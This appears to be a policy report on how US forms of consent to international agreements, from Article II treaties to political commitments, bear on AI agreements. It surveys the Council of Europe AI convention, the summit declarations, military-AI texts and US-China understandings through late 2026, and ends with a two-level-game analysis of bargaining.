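# How US participation in international AI agreements affects negotiations and compliance

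## What it means for the United States to sign, join or follow an agreement

The United States can join an international agreement and be legally bound by it, sign it without joining, follow its rules as policy without joining, or stay out. These positions carry different legal duties and give other governments different grounds for relying on US promises. The differences matter for any agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the large computing facilities that train and run them) because American companies build many of those models.

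International law determines when a state has consented to an agreement and what it then owes. The US Constitution, statutes and customary practice determine who can give that consent for the United States. The word "treaty" has a different meaning in each setting. In international law it means any written agreement between states that international law governs, while in American usage it generally means only an agreement that has gone through the Senate. Lawyers call the latter an Article II treaty, after the article of the Constitution that sets out the procedure.

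### From negotiation to entry into force

The rules on how states consent to treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. The newest party, Seychelles, acceded in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*.

To negotiate a treaty, a delegate needs "full powers", a document in which a government authorises that person to act for it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. When the talks succeed, the negotiating states adopt the text. Every state that took part in the drafting must agree, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption only fixes the wording, so a government can vote for a text and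 never join the treaty.

The next step is signature, which binds a state immediately if the text provides for that or the negotiators agreed to it. Most modern treaties also require ratification, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service survey. A government ratifies a treaty by depositing a document that establishes to the other states that it consents to be bound, or by exchanging such documents with its partner. In the United States, the president ratifies treaties after the Senate approves them, although people often write that the Senate ratifies them.

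A state that did not sign a treaty can usually join later by accession, if the treaty allows it. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification. When ratifying or acceding, a state may attach reservations, which exclude or change some terms for that state, unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's object and purpose.

A treaty enters into force when its text provides or, if the text does not specify, when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. A state that has ratified before that date is a "contracting state" and becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. From then on, it must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27).

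### What signatories and outsiders owe

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not bound by its terms, but under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided its entry into force is not unduly delayed.

This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply. If a treaty will put a stockpile under inspection, a signatory that secretly sells the stockpile to an outsider before the inspectors can come would plausibly defeat the treaty. Failing to file annual reports that the treaty will later require would not. Plenty of conduct falls between these two examples, and the Convention does not list which acts would defeat a treaty. A signatory can also end the duty simply by making clear that it does not intend to become a party.

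A state outside a treaty has even fewer obligations. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the traditional rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for such a state without its consent. The state must expressly consent to any obligations, but the other states may assume its consent to rights.

Article 38 leaves open one way around Article 34. A treaty rule can bind countries that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary international law, which arises when countries follow a general and consistent practice out of a sense of legal obligation. A new rule on training AI models would have no such practice behind it. If the United States stayed out of a frontier AI agreement, it would therefore almost certainly have no obligations under it in the agreement's early years.

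The Vienna Convention shows how a treaty's rules can apply as customary law to a country that never joined it. The United States signed the Convention on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon asked for the Senate's consent on 22 November 1971, but the Senate has never given it. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), which prints Nixon's message and the secretary of state's report, shows that the State Department already regarded the text as "the authoritative guide" to treaty law some eight years before it entered into force. The department has maintained this view, and the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes its position that "many of the provisions" are customary law. Federal courts also use the Convention as a guide to customary law. The appeals court in New York, for instance, has done so in several cases that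 Mulligan collects.

This is an example of following an agreement without joining it. Its weakness is that if only "many" of the provisions count as custom, somebody has to decide which ones. Mulligan cites the lawyer Stephen Rademaker, who testified at a Senate hearing in 2016 that the executive branch thinks the Convention generally reflects custom, while the Senate thinks it does not in some important respects. A party to the Convention could not choose among its articles in this way.

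Customary international law can bind a state to a treaty's rules of conduct even if the state never joined, but it does not give that state access to the treaty's own procedures for settling disputes. Nixon's message listed the provisions on judicial settlement and arbitration among the Convention's main benefits, including the possibility of taking certain disputes to the International Court of Justice.

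### The four American forms

The Constitution describes one way to make an international agreement, and American governments have developed others. Three of the forms now in use create binding law between countries, but political commitments do not.

An Article II treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. If all hundred attend, that means 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. The House of Representatives has no vote. The president alone conducts the negotiations, and the Senate's influence comes mostly at the end, when it can attach reservations, understandings or other conditions to its approval. The president must accept those conditions in order to ratify. (George Washington did try consulting the Senate in person beforehand, in August 1789. Observers reported that he left vowing never to do it again.)

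A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, so it needs a majority in each house, with no special supermajority requirement. Congress can vote on a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, or it can authorise a whole class of agreements in advance and leave the president to conclude them. Some statutes define this advance authority more vaguely than others. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) gives the CLOUD Act as an example of a careful authorisation. The act permits data-sharing agreements only with countries that protect privacy and civil liberties to a standard described in the statute.

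Congress has also mixed the two methods. In trade laws, it repeatedly set negotiating objectives in advance, required consultation during the talks and promised a fast vote on the result. The latest of these laws expired in 2021.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, estimated in 2009 that roughly 80 percent of US international legal commitments were agreements made under authority Congress had granted the president in advance. In *Presidential Power over International Law*, she argues that Congress usually plays no further part once it has granted that authority, so these "congressional-executive" agreements are in practice the president's own.

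A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress because the president makes it under the office's own constitutional authority. James Madison made one with Great Britain in 1813 on exchanging prisoners of war. Recent ones are more ambitious. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists several binding agreements for which the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the multilateral agreement that established the Board of Peace.

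The limits of this power are unclear. The Supreme Court has upheld presidential agreements that settle claims against foreign states, but has said little about what else the power covers. Hathaway argues that the limits are strict and that the Bush administration's security agreement with Iraq exceeded them.

An executive agreement can also draw its authority from an earlier Article II treaty, either alone or combined with a statute. For example, the United States cited both the chemical weapons treaty and its implementing statute as authority for agreements with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on the testing of laboratories. A broad AI treaty could likewise provide authority for later technical agreements.

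The last form is the political commitment, such as a summit declaration, which American lawyers call a non-binding instrument. The executive branch can make one without outside approval, so the process is fast. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, though a government that ignores it may face political consequences. Hollis (2026) adds in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that a government can usually end such a commitment at once, and that breaking it triggers no legal sanction or binding dispute settlement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, as did a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI that the State Department has reported to Congress.

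All three binding forms have equal status in international law, so a sole executive agreement binds the United States to other countries as fully as a treaty approved by 67 senators. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty covers a written agreement between states "whatever its particular designation". The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise US law for judges and lawyers, reached the same conclusion about Article II treaties and executive agreements in a draft chapter that it posted on The ALI Adviser in 2026, ahead of a vote by its members.

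The United States also could not easily get out of an agreement later by arguing that the president should have obtained the Senate's consent. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can use that argument only if the violation of its internal law was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Americans disagree about which agreements require the Senate's consent, so a foreign government could reasonably reply that any violation was not manifest.

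Even among agreements with equal legal force, some need a further statute before American courts can enforce them, which affects whether they can apply to private companies. Negotiating partners also have to consider that a later president may try to withdraw.

### Why so few agreements go to the Senate

In the first fifty years under the Constitution, the United States concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, by the State Department's count, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so executive agreements made up about 94 percent of the total. The law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith still put the share at about 94 percent in a 2018 article, and a federal judge in Washington repeated that figure in *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026).

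The Senate approved about fourteen treaties a year in the twentieth century, compared with little more than one a year in the early republic, but executive agreements came to far outnumber treaties. Hathaway counted roughly twenty ratified treaties a year in the decade before 2009, compared with two to three hundred executive agreements. The number of treaties began to fall more recently, and the American Law Institute's draft describes the Senate process as having become even rarer in the last few years.

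Recent figures for the other forms come from reports that the State Department must send to Congress. Of the 311 items it reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 88 were political commitments, as Hollis notes, and the other 223 were binding agreements.

A study of agreements from 1946 to 1972 found that 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on an earlier treaty and 5.5 percent on the president's authority alone. Nobody publishes current percentages, but the Congressional Research Service found that statutes are still the authority the State Department relies on most for binding agreements outside the Senate process.

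Hathaway attributes the shift away from Senate treaties more to Congress itself than to the two-thirds rule. The rule is an obvious reason to avoid the Senate, but it has been in place since 1789 and cannot explain when the shift happened. From the 1890s, and on a much larger scale after the Second World War, Congress passed statutes that let presidents conclude agreements on trade, foreign aid and much else. Each grant of power was small, and it freed members to work on matters that voters would reward. Taking a grant back is much harder than making it, because the president can veto the repeal.

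Congress had kept some control through the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive action without passing a new law. The Supreme Court struck it down in the 1980s, but many of the grants of authority to the president survived without it. Courts have tended to accept long-standing practice and have seldom told a president which form of agreement to use.

The 94 percent figure shows that a president who wants a binding agreement has well-used alternatives to going through the Senate, provided that an existing statute or the president's own powers cover the subject. It is not a reliable forecast for AI, because it gives an air transport agreement with Georgia the same weight as an arms control treaty.

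### What Congress gets to see

For agreements that do not go to the Senate, the main check is a duty to disclose. Congress created this duty in the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, after a subcommittee found that the executive branch had concluded military base and assistance agreements without telling Congress. The original act required the State Department to hand over the text of each binding agreement within sixty days of its entry into force. It did not cover non-binding agreements, so presidents could make important deals in that form without reporting them.

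Congress closed much of the gap with a law passed in December 2022 that took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now send Congress a monthly list of the agreements the government signed or otherwise concluded in the previous month, and list each one again when it takes effect. It must provide the text of each agreement, describe the legal authority for it and say whether carrying it out will require new legislation. It must also publish the text and legal authority on its website within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, with exceptions for classified material and some military matters.

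These duties extend to any "qualifying non-binding instrument". A political commitment with a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The department's regulation lists factors to weigh, such as whether the commitment affects the rights of people in the United States, would require changes to US law, or interests Congress or the public. A commitment also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee sent such a letter asking for the detention arrangements with El Salvador, and the department reported them the following month.

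An important frontier AI declaration would probably meet the first test. However, the statute has a large exemption for non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew attention to how much this may leave out. The Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by three law professors. Because the exemption depends on the authority behind a commitment, an understanding on AI between two intelligence services could stay out of the monthly reports.

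The department has not always met its reporting and publication deadlines. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the 311 reported items. The department had reported 90 of them late at one stage or both, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after it was concluded. Publication was late more often. GAO estimates that the department met the 120-day deadline about 53 percent of the time overall, 78 percent for political commitments and 38 percent for binding agreements.

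The legal explanations were also thin. For the non-binding instruments, the department used one stock paragraph about the president's power to conduct diplomacy. There may also be more than 90 late items, because the auditors examined only what agencies had submitted. GAO recommended that the department periodically ask agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, but the department refused.

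Some evidence suggests that the department's posting of agreements got worse after the audit period. The Lawfare Institute, which publishes a website on national security law, sued the department in March 2026, alleging that it had posted no binding agreement that had entered into force since June 2025. On 31 August the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true. The department has since posted at least some of the missing material. By late September its statements of legal authority ran up to July 2026.

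Even if the executive branch reported every agreement fully and on time, Congress would not get to vote on them. It can respond by refusing money, and it has twice denied funds for agreements that the executive branch had failed to report on time. A foreign government therefore cannot infer that Congress supports an American promise on AI just because Congress has received the text.

### The positions in order

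The table ranks the possible American positions by how strongly each binds the United States in law. Compliance may not match this ranking, because a state that follows a treaty without joining it may keep the rules better than a careless party does. Positions can also overlap. The United States, for example, is both a signatory and a follower of the Vienna Convention.

| Position | What the United States has done | What it owes in international law | Who must agree at home |
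|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Never signed, or signed and then made clear that it will not join | Nothing under the treaty; customary rules still apply | Nobody |
| Follower without joining | Keeps to some or all of the rules as policy | Nothing under the treaty; customary rules still apply | The president or an agency, within existing law |
| Participant in a political commitment | Endorsed a text that binds no state | Nothing in law, though breaking the promise has a political cost | The president; Congress may be entitled to a report |
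| Signatory | Signed a treaty that still requires ratification | Must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose | The president |
| Contracting state | Ratified or acceded before the treaty's entry into force | Must not defeat the object and purpose, unless entry into force takes unduly long | Two thirds of senators present, a majority in both houses, or the president alone, depending on the form |
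| Party with reservations | Consented to a treaty now in force, minus some terms | Every term except those that its reservations exclude or change | As for a contracting state |
| Party without reservations | Consented to the whole of a treaty now in force | Every term, in good faith; domestic law is no excuse | As for a contracting state |

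## Which AI agreements the United States has joined, signed or refused

In early December 2026 the United States was not bound by any multilateral treaty devoted to AI. It signed the first one in 2024, but that treaty has not entered into force. The other multilateral texts it has accepted on AI are political commitments or working arrangements between technical agencies. It also has a few understandings with China, some of which exist only in what American officials have told reporters.

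### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which deals with the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The United Kingdom, the EU and seven other states signed the same day. The United States had helped to draft the convention as an observer to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

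Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention's page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed twenty states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to a notice from the Council of Europe (2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Only the EU has ratified it, and the EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including all three from member states. After the requirement is met, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month, according to the law blog LexBlog. Even if four governments had ratified on 1 December 2026, the convention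 could not have entered into force before April 2027. Some commercial websites wrongly give November 2025 as the date of entry into force, but nobody had ratified the convention by then.

The Council of Europe's own page already lists the EU under "Parties", although the treaty is not yet in force for it.

American ratification would therefore help bring the convention into force, but it is not required and would supply only one of the four ratifications still missing. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, the three ratifications needed from members must come from a group of fifteen signatories that includes the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

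The United States is still a signatory. The Dutch database contains no American declaration of any kind, so the country presumably still has a duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. The American Society of International Law expects ratification to require a vote in Congress. A president might try another route available under American law, but neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump has completed one.

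The effect of ratification on frontier AI would depend partly on how the United States applied the convention to private companies. The convention requires parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to give people enough information to challenge decisions based on those systems, and to provide a way to complain. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may apply the convention's rules directly or take "other measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the rules directly, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The United States has not declared a choice.

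The convention's exemptions are broad. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes national defence, and it excludes research and development unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the training of a frontier model before its release would plausibly count as research and development. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including the one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect.

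The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that the text has the form of a binding treaty but works mostly as a signal until its institutions start operating. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on his analysis, notes that governments gain some reputation just by signing. The article gives two reasons why so few have ratified the convention. Approval at home is slow, and entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties to interpret the convention and monitor how governments carry it out. The second reason probably matters more in Washington, given what the Trump administration has said about international bodies and AI.

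### The summit declarations

Most of the political commitments on AI have come from a series of international summits, and none of the summit texts is binding. The United States and China have both changed their positions from one summit to the next.

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on identifying the risks and to keep meeting.

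In Seoul in May 2024, the United States endorsed a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. The ministers agreed to work on defining the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, which was closer to a rule than anything in the Bletchley text. China took part in the ministers' meeting but endorsed neither document.

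The two countries reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's return to office. China and about sixty other participants endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry.

A year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China. The text focuses on access to AI, economic growth and trustworthy systems, and describes its initiatives as voluntary. The day before it was published, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He evidently did not consider the declaration a form of global governance.

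### Military AI

The United States wrote one of the main texts on military AI, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Governments that endorse it pledge to review new systems for legality, test them, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China had not.

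The first draft also contained a promise to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that promise from the November version, which made the text easier for some governments to endorse and left the issue to be addressed elsewhere.

A separate series of summits deals with the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the final document of the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country signed at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only about 35 of the 85 countries present did.

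The United States refused the A Coruña document and endorsed the New Delhi one within three weeks of each other. Both texts were non-binding, so legal form cannot explain why the administration treated them differently. The A Coruña document covered military use of AI, and governments guard their freedom more closely on that subject than on access and growth, which the New Delhi text covered.

### The UN bodies and the network of institutes

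The United States has sometimes supported work on AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which created no institution. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and China was among the co-sponsors.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty members and assesses the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss policy, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. A month later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

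The administration acted on that view in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only write reports, so the objection was to the UN taking on the subject at all. The vote did not keep Americans off the panel, because members serve as individual experts rather than as government representatives.

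In November 2024 the United States, under the Biden administration, hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and became the network's first chair. The other founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom; China was not a founder.

The Trump administration replaced "safety" in the American institute's name with "standards and innovation" in June 2025. The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that December, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, and the United States remained a member. Members share methods for testing models and run joint tests, but the arrangement does not oblige governments to act on the results.

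### The understandings with China

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments' only substantive agreed statement came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own published account of the meeting, and the two accounts match on it.

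The Lima statement is therefore the best documented of the understandings. It covers only one kind of decision and includes no way to check compliance. Both governments had their own good reasons not to hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, so they probably gave up little by agreeing to it.

The next step came under Trump, when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had "established" a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had "agreed to establish" a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel had therefore not yet been set up, and the sentence about it did not define an incident or name an office that would answer a call.

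China's foreign ministry confirmed the main points. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes its statement as a single page with few details that includes a mechanism for AI incidents and talks on AI planned for November. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese statement instead called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference is minor, but it shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other leaves out of its official text.

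Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, because the United States was leading by at least a year. An exchange of views and an incident channel are compatible with those limits.

The White House had promised the next exchange by November, and The Korea Times took this to mean Trump and Xi's own meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. The limits took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

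In Shenzhen, the leaders issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, which appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and none mentions AI. In the nuclear point, the leaders promise talks on reducing risks but do not repeat the Lima sentence on human control.

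Separate accounts describe what Xi and Trump agreed on AI. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi proposed that both countries coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also contained a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI and a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. The readout gave no timetable.

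The American account is more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was at the talks, told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He then gave only the narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

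A rule about any military decision would cover an air defence system that picks and fires at incoming missiles faster than its crew can react. A rule about starting major operations would not cover that system or most of what armed forces currently want from AI. Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets without time to read it is involved in some sense. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

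VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Beijing's omission is only weak evidence that Bessent invented it, because its readout also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, all live issues between the two countries. Xi's remark about human control is also compatible with what Bessent described. Still, unlike the Lima sentence, which both governments confirmed in writing, this understanding has no written confirmation from either.

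On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to set up guardrails on AI: "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." He didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) presented this as Trump's view that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards. It also quoted Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

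The announcement was a surprise because Trump had told the APEC summit that same week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an arrangement between two governments, on terms that Washington helps to set, is very different from a global regulator. It is unclear whether Trump had anything more definite in mind.

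Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had yet explained how the military understanding would work. An oral agreement can bind states in international law, but nothing in Bessent's account suggests that either leader meant to create a legal obligation. The understanding is at most a political commitment, and it has no public text. The two leaders plan to meet next at the G20 summit near Miami in December.

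### The record and its pattern

The table sorts the agreements by legal status, from the binding treaty to understandings with no joint text. It omits the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 because that accord is domestic.

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | US position | China's position | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Not in force at the last available count (October); only the EU had ratified |
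| US-led declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | No | Wrote and endorsed it | Had not endorsed it by late 2024 | Nearly 60 endorsements by late 2024 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Led to further summits |
| Seoul declaration and ministers' statement | May 2024 | No | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither | Political commitments only |
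| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | Refused | Endorsed | Political commitment without the US |
| A Coruña document on military AI | February 2026 | No | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | About 35 endorsements |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary initiatives |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created August 2025 | No | Voted against the panel's membership | Voted for it | Panel appointed; first Dialogue planned for July 2026 |
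| Network of national AI institutes | November 2024 | No | Founding member and first chair | Not a founding member | Renamed in December 2025 |
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | November 2024 | No | Affirmed by Biden | Affirmed by Xi | In both governments' accounts |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | No | Agreed | Agreed | Leaders discussed AI in November; few public details of the channel |
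| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | No | Agreed, according to Bessent | No written confirmation | No public text |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | No | Announced by Trump | Xi called for coordination on AI safety | No details published |

No US administration has accepted a binding obligation under an AI treaty. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention four and a half months before leaving office, which left little time to seek ratification. The Trump administration has neither ratified the convention nor formally renounced it.

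Biden's administration endorsed every non-binding summit declaration in the table that it was offered. Trump's has been selective about non-binding texts, and its choices depend more on the forum and the subject than on legal form. It refused the Paris statement and opposed the UN panel, though neither could have bound it. It stayed in a technical network with mostly allied members, endorsed a New Delhi text about access and growth, and made its own arrangements with China. A dozen or so cases over four years are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the current administration will consider promises on AI when it negotiates with a few governments and no international body supervises the result.

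The overlap with China is even smaller. Both countries have endorsed two of the general summit declarations (Bletchley and New Delhi) and the first call to action on military AI. They also have the Lima sentence, the Dialogue and the promised incident channel. None of these limits how either country trains a frontier model or gives either government a way to check what the other is doing.

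## Bargaining while American ratification is in doubt

Governments drafting a treaty with the United States know that it may need the votes of 67 senators. American negotiators can use this as a reason to demand a more favourable text, but it also makes their own promises less reliable.

### The two-level game

Analysts usually treat this as a two-level game, a model the political scientist Robert Putnam set out in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other over a text at one level, and each must get the result accepted at home at the other. Putnam calls this acceptance "ratification" even when nobody holds a formal vote. For instance, labour unions can defeat a deal with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme. Those at home can only accept or reject the text, because any change reopens the international talks.

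A government's "win-set" is the range of agreements that would be accepted at home. Negotiators can succeed only with a text that lies in every side's win-set, and the Senate's two-thirds rule makes the American one smaller than a simple majority would. *A Remedy for Congressional Exclusion from Contemporary International Agreement Making* (Harrington, 2016) quotes Hathaway's measurements of the difference for the Congress elected in 2004. When senators were ranked from most liberal to most conservative on a common scale of ideology, the 67th was just over twice as conservative as the 51st, and when the order was reversed, the 67th was just over twice as liberal as the 51st.

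A small win-set can help a country's negotiators. Suppose a treaty could regulate AI companies at any level of strictness from 0 to 100, and the American negotiators want a low number. Their partner's parliament would accept anything from 40 upwards. If a simple majority of the Senate would accept anything up to 70, the result could fall anywhere between 40 and 70. If the two-thirds rule lowers the Senate's limit to 50, the range narrows to between 40 and 50, which suits the Americans. If the limit drops to 30, no treaty is possible, because the partner's parliament would reject anything the Senate would accept.

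The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". This became known as the tied-hands argument. One of his examples was an American delegation whose position is constrained by law. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. President Carter told Panama's leader in a letter that further American concessions would endanger the treaty.

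Partners can respond to this tactic by insisting that the Americans secure negotiating flexibility at home before the talks begin, or by citing the difficulty of getting a deal through their own parliaments.

Other governments also have reason to worry that a deal won't be kept. Putnam distinguishes between breaking an agreement for gain and being unable to keep it because ratification failed, and he calls the second involuntary defection. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs valuation method called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. This made further deals so difficult that Congress passed a trade law in 1974 guaranteeing a straight yes-or-no vote on the next one. The two kinds of defection can also be hard to tell apart, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

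Partners sometimes act first despite such doubts. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices, a step Congress had been blocking. Germany and Japan enacted their measures more than six months before Carter acted, and he still kept his promise. His negotiators had been careful to promise only what he could deliver.

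Putnam concludes that the American separation of powers increases the bargaining power of US negotiators, but also makes other governments warier of dealing with them and leaves less room for cooperation. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on when each side has to make its concessions.

### When the partner pays

In another hypothetical case, a partner gains 100 if the United States ratifies a treaty, and the chance of ratification is 0.3. In return, the United States wants a concession that would leave the partner 40 worse off.

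If the partner has to make its concession at signature, it loses 40 for certain and gains 30 on average, so it should refuse. If the concession is due only when the United States ratifies, the partner has a 0.3 chance of a net gain of 60 and otherwise loses nothing. That is worth 18 on average, so it should accept.

| Chance of US ratification | Average result if the partner pays at signature | Average result if the partner pays on ratification |
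|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −30 | +6 |
| 0.3 | −10 | +18 |
| 0.4 | 0 | +24 |
| 0.7 | +30 | +42 |

Making a concession at signature makes sense for a country only when the chance of American ratification is above 0.4, which is the value of what the country gives up divided by the value of what it gains. If the concession takes effect only on ratification, it makes sense at any chance above zero, as long as the country gains more than it gives up.

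Many concessions in a treaty are changes to its wording, which partners normally make before they know whether the United States will join. If they soften an article to suit the United States, the softer article governs every party once the treaty is in force, even if the United States never joins. The United States takes on the treaty's obligations only if it joins, and until then it has at most a signatory's weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

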